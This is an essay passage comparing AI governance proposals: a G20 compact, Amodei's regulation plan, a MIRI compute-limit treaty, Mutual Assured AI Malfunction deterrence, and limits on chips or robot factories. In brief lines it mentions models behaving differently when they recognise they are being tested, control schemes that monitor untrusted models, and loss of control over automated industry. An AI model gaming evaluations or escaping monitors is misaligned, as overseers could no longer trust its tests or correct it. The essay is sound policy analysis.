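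In "We need to draw a line in the sand" (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a sensible place to discuss factories because its members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which make most of the world's industrial robots. But the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, is seeking agreement on principles, and "human oversight" could mean anything from approving each new plant to receiving a monthly report. The compact would affect production only if its drafters chose something close to human approval of each plant.

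### Capture and competition with China

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan "met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" ("AI leaders beg", Axios, 2026), which means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Anthropic already works with outside evaluators and can afford a large compliance staff. A smaller rival approaching the frontier might need a licensed tester's permission to catch up, under rules that Anthropic had helped to write.

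This worry is reasonable for the testing rules but applies less to the waiting period, which restricts a company that has moved ahead and gives everyone else time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules. A company seeking only protection would be unlikely to ask for either, though the wording of an actual bill would matter more than an essay.

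Critics who want stronger rules object to Anthropic's strategy as a whole. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices by example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also pulls them towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz still supports keeping both state laws and liability.

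The other common objection is that China wouldn't wait. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If each wait shortened that lead by its full length, a 90-day rule would use up a six-month lead in two generations, and a 60-day rule would use up a twelve-month lead in six. The actual loss would be smaller, because research would continue with the older models. Still, the United States could lose its lead under a rule that lasted through all six of Häggström's generations.

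Amodei proposes slowing China down too, by restricting its access to chips. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. Amodei also wants safety talks with China, and notes that the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

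These two policies conflict, because China has less reason to accept limits on its models from a country that is trying to deny it chips, and more reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeded, the export controls would stop working, and so would any later agreement that relied on them.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

MIRI's researchers want to stop the race altogether. "An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence" (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading AI chip from 2022, would have to keep the chips at a registered site that inspectors could monitor.

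The treaty focuses on chips because they are much easier to control than software. A model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and all of them depend on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. Large numbers of chips also need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Sixteen H100s running at typical efficiency would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a hidden group of chips just under the limit wouldn't be much of a threat.

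Better algorithms would weaken the limit over time. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling to a sixth each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over two and a half years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. This ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on compute, because a few researchers could work out a better training method without using many of the chips that inspectors can count.

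The main objection is that the United States and China would have to give up what both consider a decisive technology, at about the same time, while each suspected the other of cheating. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this doesn't yet exist. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because people would lose the benefits of AI, including medical ones. The concern about authoritarian states has less force against a treaty that China had signed and inspectors could check. People would lose the benefits even if everyone complied, and how much that should count against a halt depends on how likely catastrophe is thought to be.

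A treaty of this kind could also cover factories. If each robot carried a chip a tenth as powerful as an H100, 160 robots would have as much computing power as the treaty allows outside registered sites. If those chips counted toward the limit, inspectors would soon be visiting automated plants. Manufacturers would presumably lobby for an exemption, since the chips are meant to run robots rather than train new models. An exemption would leave a large amount of computing power outside the treaty, most of it in the machines that matter most for production.

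### Deterrence by sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) offers a plan that rivals could follow without trusting each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect any great power to try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. A threatened country could start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply and finally bomb its data centres. If every country knew this, each would hold back from building such an AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

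They also propose controls to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and advise countries to produce more of their own chips and drones. Domestic production might make a country safer from blockade, but it would also give the country more automated industry that an AI could one day run.

The main objection is that deterrence works only if each side can see what the other is doing. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are answering customers' questions or improving the next model. Under the software feedback equation with r = 2, the tenth doubling takes six days, so a country might have to decide within a week whether to attack, with little idea of what its rival had achieved. It might wait until it was too late, or start a needless war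 because it misread an ordinary training run.

Deterrence also wouldn't prevent a loss of control that both sides drifted into. Two countries could stop each other from building superintelligence and still hand their factories to the AI they already had. In "AI 2027", each country hands over its factories because it fears the other.

Threatening sabotage might work better against a robot industry than against a model. Building a robot industry would take years and use land, steel and electricity that satellites can see, so a rival would have time to issue warnings before attacking. The threat would weaken as the industry grew, because a country with ten large automated plants could lose them all in one night, while one with 10,000 could rebuild whatever an attack destroyed.

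### Models, chips or factories

These proposals intervene at different stages between a training run and an industry that no longer needs people.

| Limit on | How early it works | How well others can check it | If one country stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Before or during training | Poorly without access to the company | Its developers carry on, and copies can spread abroad |
| Chips | Before training, but weakens as algorithms improve | Fairly well for large sites, poorly for small ones | It falls behind unless it can make advanced chips or smuggle them |
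| Factories | Last, when AI is already capable | Well for size, poorly for purpose | Others can see its industry growing but may struggle to stop it |

Limits on models act early enough to prevent nearly every scenario, including those with engineered cells or nanofactories, which inspectors might never see. But these limits depend on tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers are also working on ways to get useful work from models they don't trust, mostly by having people and other models check what those models do.

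Chips are the best point of control for now, because they are easier to track than models and because both software research and robot factories need them. This advantage won't last indefinitely, since algorithms keep improving and AI could eventually help a country build the chip industry it lacks.

Limits on factories come last, but they weaken more slowly than limits on chips. A better algorithm can multiply what the same chips do, while a robot arm still lifts one part at a time. A cap on the number of robots would therefore be about as strict five years later, as long as officials also tracked how productive each robot was.

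Binder doubts that such a cap could hold worldwide, because some state would always permit automation for the sake of growth. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's industry doubled it every year while everyone else stood still, it would match all the others combined in less than seven years. But a small economy has low closure, so the country would have to buy chips, precision gears and machine tools from countries that had agreed to the limit, and they could refuse to sell.

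Binder's argument is much stronger if the state is China, which has roughly 30 per cent of world manufacturing and makes most of its own machinery. At the same rate, it would match everyone else in little more than a year once its economy had shifted towards building machines. The same would be true, to a lesser extent, of the United States. A limit on factories could therefore work without dozens of small countries, but it would need both China and the United States, and any serious agreement would have to start with them.

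Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could meanwhile each add a threshold for physical production to their own frameworks, and require outside approval before anyone used a model that could keep a chip plant or power station running without staff. Such a rule would take effect years before a robot industry grew large. The threshold would also be easier to test than a limit on intelligence, because an inspector could try the model on a simulated plant, then keep the staff of a real plant away for a week and record what stopped working.
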